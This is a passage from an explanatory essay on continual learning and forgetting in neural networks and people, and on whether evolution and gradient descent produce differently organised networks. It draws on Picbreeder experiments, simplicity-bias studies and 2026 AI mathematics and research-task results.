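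Engineers have borrowed the idea of protecting connections. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each weight matters for old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In the two-task example, both weights matter equally for task A. If the penalty for changing them counts as much in the loss as the error on B, training on B stops when the first weight reaches 2. The neuron then outputs 3 on A and 2 on B, each off by 1. The penalty limits forgetting here, but it also keeps training from reaching the weights that solve both tasks.

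### People forget too

People lose much of what they learn, especially if they stop using it. In 1984, Harry Bahrick tested over 700 people who had studied Spanish at school, some of them 50 years earlier. They had forgotten a lot in the first three to six years, but what was left stayed largely intact for about the next 25 years, even though most of them had hardly practised.

Even a first language can become unusable. A 2003 study by Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. They recognised Korean sentences no better than French people who had never learned Korean. But in a 2017 study, Jiyoun Choi and colleagues taught Korean speech sounds to Korean adoptees in the Netherlands, who learned them faster than other Dutch speakers. Some of the adoptees' early learning had survived even though ordinary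 questions did not reveal it, as in O'Neill and colleagues' model.

People also lose some of their ability to learn. In 2018, Joshua Hartshorne and colleagues estimated from about 670,000 people's results on an online English test that the ability to learn grammar starts to decline at about 17. Adults still learn new words, jobs and faces, so the decline is far milder than the collapse of the simulated ant.

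However, the order of practice affects people and networks differently. In 2018, Timo Flesch and colleagues compared the two on a task with pictures of trees, where the right choice depended on leafiness in one setting and branchiness in the other. People who practised one rule at a time did better on a later mixed test than those who had switched between the rules throughout. Ordinary networks needed mixed practice, and forgot the first rule if they learned the two in turn. People must have had some way of keeping the rules separate that the networks lacked.

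### Learning after release

Developers have several ways to let a released model learn from experience. The simplest is to leave its parameters unchanged and put a record of past work into the prompt. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works by giving a system a series of related problems. In one example, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and the database changes halfway through. The researchers compare the system's score with its score when it starts each problem afresh, and express the gain as a share of the possible improvement.

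The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt and no special memory software, gained 25.4 per cent. A gain of that size would raise a score of 50 out of 100 without experience to about 63. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent from its full history but only 7.8 per cent from keeping notes. Systems often stuck to wrong early conclusions even after being told that their answers were wrong. The models tested date from spring 2026, and leading models have since become much better at learning unfamiliar games, so their gains here may be larger now.

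A prompt can't hold a lifetime, though. A million tokens is only about as much as a child hears in four weeks.

**Test-time training** changes some parameters while the model reads. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the text itself supplies the training signal for a small set of "fast weights". The other parameters stay fixed, as *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) explains. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported in 2025 that with this approach, a model with 3 billion parameters could use a text of 128,000 tokens about as well as an ordinary transformer and 2.7 times as fast. However, it was much worse at recalling exact details. If every passage changes the fast weights equally, irrelevant text can dilute what they store, according to *Select-TTT* (2026). Many of these methods discard the changes when the text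 ends, so they extend the model's working memory more than its long-term knowledge.

*Nested Learning* proposed a range of learning speeds instead of two. Its model, Hope, has some parts that update often and others that update rarely. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text somewhat better than a transformer of the same size, but this result does not show that it can accumulate knowledge over months. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes other methods with a "sleep" phase, which moves what a model has learned from its prompt into its long-term parameters.

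**Sparse memory updates** limit how many parameters each new fact can change. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large table of memory slots and trained only the slots that the model used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Learning a set of new facts this way lowered the model's score on older questions by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they trained a small add-on to the model's weights and 89 per cent when they trained all the parameters.

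These methods all have weaknesses. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight of them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions after each stage, raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It fine-tunes the model using an earlier version of the same model as a teacher. But methods of that kind were slow to replace outdated facts, and reinforcement learning was better at that.

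In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict when they edited single facts. One editing method's changes lasted in all 13 settings they tried, but the method also disturbed unrelated behaviour in every one.

Combining methods helps a little. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so only experience from earlier tasks could raise the scores.

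| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in the prompt, plus reinforcement learning on the weights | 51.6% |

When the prompt included past attempts, the model looked up less information but often skipped checks that the current task required. Training the weights restored some of those checks.

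Some networks already learn continually in commercial use. In 2022 ByteDance described Monolith, a recommendation system that trains on users' actions as they arrive and sends updated parameters to the live system within minutes. Forgetting does little harm there, because last year's clicks are weak evidence of what people want today. In September 2025 the company Cursor reported that it was updating its code-completion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often.

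Factories keep old machines in use as new ones arrive, so a network used for maintenance must learn about the new machines without forgetting the old ones. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning cut measures of cost by more than 40 per cent compared with other methods. All these systems do one narrow job, and none accumulates general knowledge as a person does.

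### Is gradient descent at fault?

The case against gradient descent is that it improves performance on the current examples but does nothing to protect anything else. Replay, protected weights, sparse updates and new neurons all have to be added separately. If a method needs that many additions to keep learning, it is reasonable to say the method itself lacks something.

But selection has the same weakness. Cave fish have lost their eyes over many generations in the dark, and a language model lost some of its general knowledge when trained with Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategy. Cichon and Gan's experiments in mice showed that synapses do not solve the problem alone either. The brain also needs inhibitory circuits that separate tasks, and probably a hippocampus that replays memories. A better learning rule can reduce interference, as prospective configuration did in small networks,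 but how the whole system organises its learning seems to matter most. Engineers can build such a system around gradient descent.

Companies freeze a model's weights partly for commercial and safety reasons. A company can test one fixed model and serve it to millions of people. If every user's copy kept learning, the company would have to store each copy's changes, and the original safety tests might no longer apply.

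Retraining from scratch on all the old and new data avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, so continual learning does not obviously let the brain learn anything a network can't, though it may let the brain learn with less processing. Suppose a network has to absorb each day's data for ten years. Retraining every day on all the data so far would mean processing 6.7 million days' worth of data, about 1,800 times as much as had arrived. Mixing each day's data with an equal amount of old data would only double the processing, but by the end the network would review an average old example only about once in ten years.

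The former students in Bahrick's study kept much of their Spanish with hardly more practice than that. We don't know whether a network could do the same, because O'Neill and colleagues taught theirs only 20 facts, and Asawa and colleagues used sequences of only tens of problems.

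## Do evolution and gradient descent find different solutions to the same task?

Two networks can give the same answers but work very differently inside, just as two pupils can both multiply correctly when one understands the method and the other has memorised the table. How a network organises what it has learned may affect how easily it learns something new and how much it forgets in the process. If evolution tends to produce better organised networks than gradient descent does, brains could have an advantage that performance tests would not detect.

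Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that something like this is true. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025, revised October 2026) compares networks that people bred, much as they breed dogs, with networks that gradient descent trained to do exactly the same thing.

### Networks that draw pictures

Each network in the comparison draws a single picture. Its inputs are a point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and its output is the colour of that point. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input, which nobody could show for a language model. Researchers can also plot a hidden neuron's activity at every point to see what that neuron contributes.

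The neurons use a mixture of functions, including waves and bell curves, that make regular patterns easy to produce. A bell curve centred on the middle of the picture has the same value at equal distances to the left and right. If later neurons get their information about horizontal position only from a neuron that uses this curve, everything they produce is symmetrical between left and right, and a change to one of their connections changes both sides of the picture.

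The bred networks came from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a network, and chose one or more as parents. The site then produced new networks by randomly changing the parents' connection strengths and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from. The site as a whole had no target. Most networks of this type draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a butterfly, an apple and a skull.

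Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then gave the layered network random connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull's colours at all 65,536 points. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

The two networks look very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It uses only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and many neurons show fine, irregular patches that look nothing like a skull.

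### Changing one connection at a time

To test what a connection does, the researchers run a weight sweep, in which they gradually change that connection's strength, leave the others alone, and redraw the picture at each step. In the bred skull, one connection opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the bred apple, one connection swings the stem from side to side. Sweeping a connection in the trained networks usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning.

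Kumar and colleagues call the bred networks' organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network stores each idea once and reuses it, and factored because the network keeps independent things separate. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation, in which a network stores the same idea several times in disconnected pieces that interfere with unrelated abilities. For example, a network that stored arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics would have to learn any better method of addition once for each subject. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of representation, even when the network performs perfectly.

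The trained skull network could be as tidy as the bred one, but with each feature spread over a combination of neurons. To check this, the researchers rearranged each layer's activity mathematically to look for hidden features, and also changed many connections at once in random directions. The trained skull still looked disordered, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. Networks built only from the simple neurons common in deep learning were disordered too. But the detailed evidence comes from three pictures and is judged largely by eye. The published examples are also each network's best sweeps, although the full set is available online.

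### People, goals and growing layouts

When mutations are very small, selection follows the gradient on average, so the difference between the skulls probably has causes other than selection. There are at least three possible causes.

People selected the images, and people like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before any image looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Natural selection isn't guided by a liking for symmetry, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that evolution can still favour well-organised lineages because they adapt more easily.

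Nobody was aiming for a skull, either. Some of the skull's ancestor images looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The evolved network also grew from a handful of connections, so new parts could build on older ones, whereas gradient descent had to adjust a full-sized network all at once.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that a fixed goal matters more than gradient descent, and expect evolution towards a fixed goal to have the same fault. Their main evidence is an experiment in Woolley and Stanley (2011), *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. It used Picbreeder's software to evolve six of the site's pictures again, but selected images by their similarity to the target instead of by visitors' choices. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 networks per generation.

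| Target | Successful runs, of 20 | Generations needed | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections in new network | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warped pattern | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

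Woolley and Stanley argue that runs fail because the steps towards a picture often don't resemble it. The eye's early ancestors looked nothing like an eye, so selecting by similarity would have eliminated them. Such selection instead favours small patches that each make the picture slightly more similar, and the network grows as it adds them. This would explain the extra connections even in the successful runs.

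The experiment supports the idea that goals matter, but less strongly than the table suggests. A network with too many connections is not necessarily fractured, and Woolley and Stanley did not run weight sweeps. The new runs also lasted much longer, so they had more time to accumulate connections. The speed comparison relies on hindsight too. Picbreeder found the skull after about 1,100 pictures, whereas each failed run tried 4.5 million, but nobody on Picbreeder had to find that particular skull. That made their task much easier, just as dealing any hand of cards is easier than dealing a specific one. Woolley and Stanley accept that people could hardly breed the skull again from scratch, but they argue that a search should get credit for reliably finding interesting things, even if it can't find the same one twice.

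If the target is known in advance, gradient descent is clearly the better search method. It reproduced the skull easily, while selection failed all 20 times. But gradient descent needed the layered network. Kumar and colleagues tried it three times on the original sparse layout, and it got stuck each time. Evolution had reached a solution in that layout by changing the layout along the way.

### AI agents as breeders

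Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) tested whether human taste was essential by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. In each session, an agent chose a published picture or a random starting population, bred it for 20 generations, and published one result. A full run had 2,000 sessions.

The agents kept producing the same subjects. Some runs produced huge numbers of almost identical soda cans seen from above, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept making shapes like mushrooms. Variety improved when the researchers gave the agents up to 1,000 different personalities, such as a bored teenager trying to break the system. The agents' collection then scored 0.734 on one measure of subject variety, compared with 0.730 for the human collection. However, between 10 and 20 per cent of the agents' collection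 was noisy patterns with no recognisable subject.

Earle and colleagues ran a weight sweep on one skull that the agents had bred. Even the connections with the largest effects changed the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But no connection controlled just the mouth or just an eye. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, describes this skull as less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent but less cleanly organised than the one people bred.

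This suggests that a search can produce fairly tidy networks without people choosing at each step. But the evidence is a single skull, cruder than the original, and the researchers did not train a gradient-descent copy of it for comparison. The layout of the skull's network also grew during breeding, as on Picbreeder. The search also had a goal of sorts, because the instructions told the agents to evolve pictures of familiar objects.

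### Can gradient descent produce tidy networks?

If disorder comes from a missing preference for regular patterns, engineers may be able to add that preference to the loss. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues tried this in *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026). Their team includes Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who wrote the original paper with Kumar and Clune.

Their method trains a second network alongside the main one. In one version, the second network compresses each neuron's pattern into two numbers and then tries to rebuild it from them. It rebuilds regular patterns more accurately than irregular ones. The rebuilding error is added to the main network's loss, so gradient descent has to find patterns that both draw the picture and compress well. To keep the second network from learning to rebuild irregular patterns too, the researchers train it only on the parts it already rebuilds best.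 A network trained this way drew Picbreeder's butterfly with visibly more regular internal patterns.

Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether the same pressure helps a network learn. They used division in which numbers start again from zero after 96, much as hours start again after 12. An ordinary transformer solved its training problems in under 1,000 steps but got almost all new problems wrong for tens of thousands more. Then it learned the general rule, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. With the second network, the transformer typically reached this point in about a twelfth as many steps. The task is tiny, and the count excludes training the second network. Still, the result links regular internal patterns to faster learning, and Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary to produce such patterns.

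A network's layout also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a bred network but randomised most of its connection strengths before training it by gradient descent. Many of the resulting patterns were symmetrical. They also took densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns nearly duplicated another neuron's, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 connections to 343, and its remaining patterns became clearer.

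The researchers scored these networks by changing each connection slightly and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while those pruned by similarity scored above zero on all three. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped when the network was a little shallower or deeper. Even under the best conditions, gradient descent did not find the bred network's solution, although the layout allowed it.

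Gradient descent can also find a tidy solution on its own if the data has clear parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Each of the 432 symbols stood for one combination of the five outputs, but nothing in the data revealed this. A transformer could have tracked the combined state of all five processes, which takes 242 dimensions, or each process separately, which takes only 10. Its internal activity settled into about 10 dimensions. When the researchers made the processes harder to separate, the transformer still treated them as separate at first, even though this made its predictions slightly worse.

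The transformer was trained on many sequences generated by the same five processes, while the skull network was trained on only one picture. Training on one symmetrical picture does little to make a network treat the symmetry as a general rule, since the network can match the left and right sides separately without increasing its loss. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it unifies the two sides.

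### Why the choice of search may hardly matter

Some researchers think that the search method has little influence on what a network learns, because most networks that fit the same examples behave in similar ways. They argue this by counting. Suppose a genome has 20 binary digits, and a growth process reads only as many as it needs to build a pattern. If the recipe for stripes takes 5 digits, all 2¹⁵ (32,768) genomes that begin with those 5 produce stripes, while only one genome produces an irregular pattern whose recipe takes all 20. Random mutation would therefore find stripes 32,768 times as often as the irregular pattern, even if selection didn't favour them.

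In 2022 Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and colleagues reported a bias of this kind in biology. Simple and symmetrical forms were much more common in protein clusters, RNA folds and a model of a gene network than they would be if every possible form were equally likely. So evolution can produce regular structures without selecting for regularity.

The same counting works for networks, with parameters in place of the genome. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Louis gave small networks random parameters. Each network answered yes or no to each of 128 possible inputs, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ different sets of answers. Simple sets of answers turned up vastly more often than they would if all sets were equally likely.

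Trained networks may do well on new examples because most of the parameter settings that fit the training data compute something fairly simple, which is often right. A search that picks from these settings more or less at random will then generalise, whatever method it uses. Chris Mingard, Louis and colleagues tested this idea in 2021. They estimated how often random parameters that fit a set of training images would give each possible set of answers on new images, and found that gradient descent arrived at those answers with closely matching probabilities. In Bayesian terms, the architecture supplies a prior that favours simple functions, and gradient descent behaves roughly as if it sampled from the networks that fit the data.

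In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues repeatedly guessed all of a network's parameters at random until the network classified every training image correctly. Networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. But guessing is feasible only with very few training images. If each answer were a coin toss between two categories, a random network would classify all 16 images in a set correctly about once in 65,000 tries, and all 60 in a larger set about once in 10¹⁸.

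Later work has limited the argument in two ways. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared guessed and trained networks of different sizes, again with few images. Making networks wider improved the trained ones but not the guessed ones, so gradient descent must have done more than pick common solutions. Adding layers made both kinds worse, which suggests the architecture was responsible. In the same year, Damien Teney and colleagues showed that the tendency of networks to compute simple functions depends on components such as the function each neuron applies. With some choices of components, random networks tend to compute complicated functions.

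Together, these studies suggest that architecture often matters more than the search method, at least for small problems. That would shift attention from natural selection as a method to what it selected, such as the brain's cell types and wiring rules. But the studies measured only the networks' outputs, and the two skull networks produce the same output, so these results can't explain why the two differ internally.

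Counting the possible internal structures does not clearly predict whether a network will use one circuit for both halves of a face or two separate circuits. Sharing one circuit requires fewer exact parameter values, which should make sharing more common. But in a densely connected network, sharing also requires that the spare connections not interfere, which should make it rarer. This second effect may be why pruning and sparse wiring helped in Do and colleagues' experiments.

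Networks that work differently inside also don't necessarily give better answers. In *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, Vegesna and Dahal (2025) used evolution to search for patterns of neuron activity that would lead to the right label for each training image. They then trained a network by gradient descent to reproduce those patterns. Its internal activity developed differently from that of an ordinary trained network, and its accuracy on three image datasets approached but did not exceed the ordinary network's. The network trained to reproduce the patterns also had three times as many layers in each block as the one used for the search.

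### Are large models fractured?

Large models are too complicated to inspect every neuron's complete pattern, so the evidence comes mostly from inconsistent behaviour. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but failed all three trials with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Each result suggests that the model had stored one skill in several places or could use it only in some contexts.

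GPT-4 got the sums with animals right. The newer model may have unified its arithmetic, or learned enough separate tricks to cover more cases. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Schools don't teach addition this way, but it works, and combining two methods is not necessarily a fault.

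Language models also often seem to store a fact differently for different kinds of question, according to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). A model that could fill in a blank with a fact could usually answer an open question about it. But when a model learned a fact through multiple-choice questions, it often could not use it to complete a sentence until much later, if ever. Disabling what a model used for one kind of question damaged its answers to only some of the other kinds.

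But people are inconsistent in similar ways. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann studied five children who sold goods in street markets in Recife, Brazil. The children got 98 per cent of sums right when the researchers posed as customers, but 37 per cent when the same kinds of sums were set as bare arithmetic in a written test. A language model with the same gap would be a clear example of fracture. No one has run a weight sweep on a brain, so the claim that evolution gave people a more unified organisation depends on an analogy with Picbreeder.

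### At the edge of knowledge

Kumar and colleagues expect current models to perform poorly at the edge of human knowledge, where people have written little. With enough examples, a fractured network can learn a separate trick for every common case, so its weakness should appear where examples are scarce. This prediction has been tested in 2026.

AI results in mathematics from 2026 are strong evidence against this. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz,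 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. An AI system also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

The evidence for originality varies. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. There is no such dispute about the Unique Games construction, which is also hard to describe as a collection of memorised tricks.

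A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the number of attempts made up for the clumsiness. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work. If a single attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In mathematics, a computer can check which attempt is right, so the failures don't matter. On this view, discovery takes more attempts because of fracture but is still possible.

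AI models have done less well at research that can't be checked automatically. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

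The hypothesis predicts that models will reuse old ideas, but Epoch examined the models' work, not their internal organisation. The way models are trained offers a simpler explanation. Developers can automatically reward a correct proof or a working program as often as they like, but they have no comparable way to reward good judgement about which finding matters. If fracture were the main problem, the models should have found new mathematics harder than summarising the results of a research project. They found it easier, so their weaknesses seem to depend more on whether a computer can check the answer than on how new the material is.
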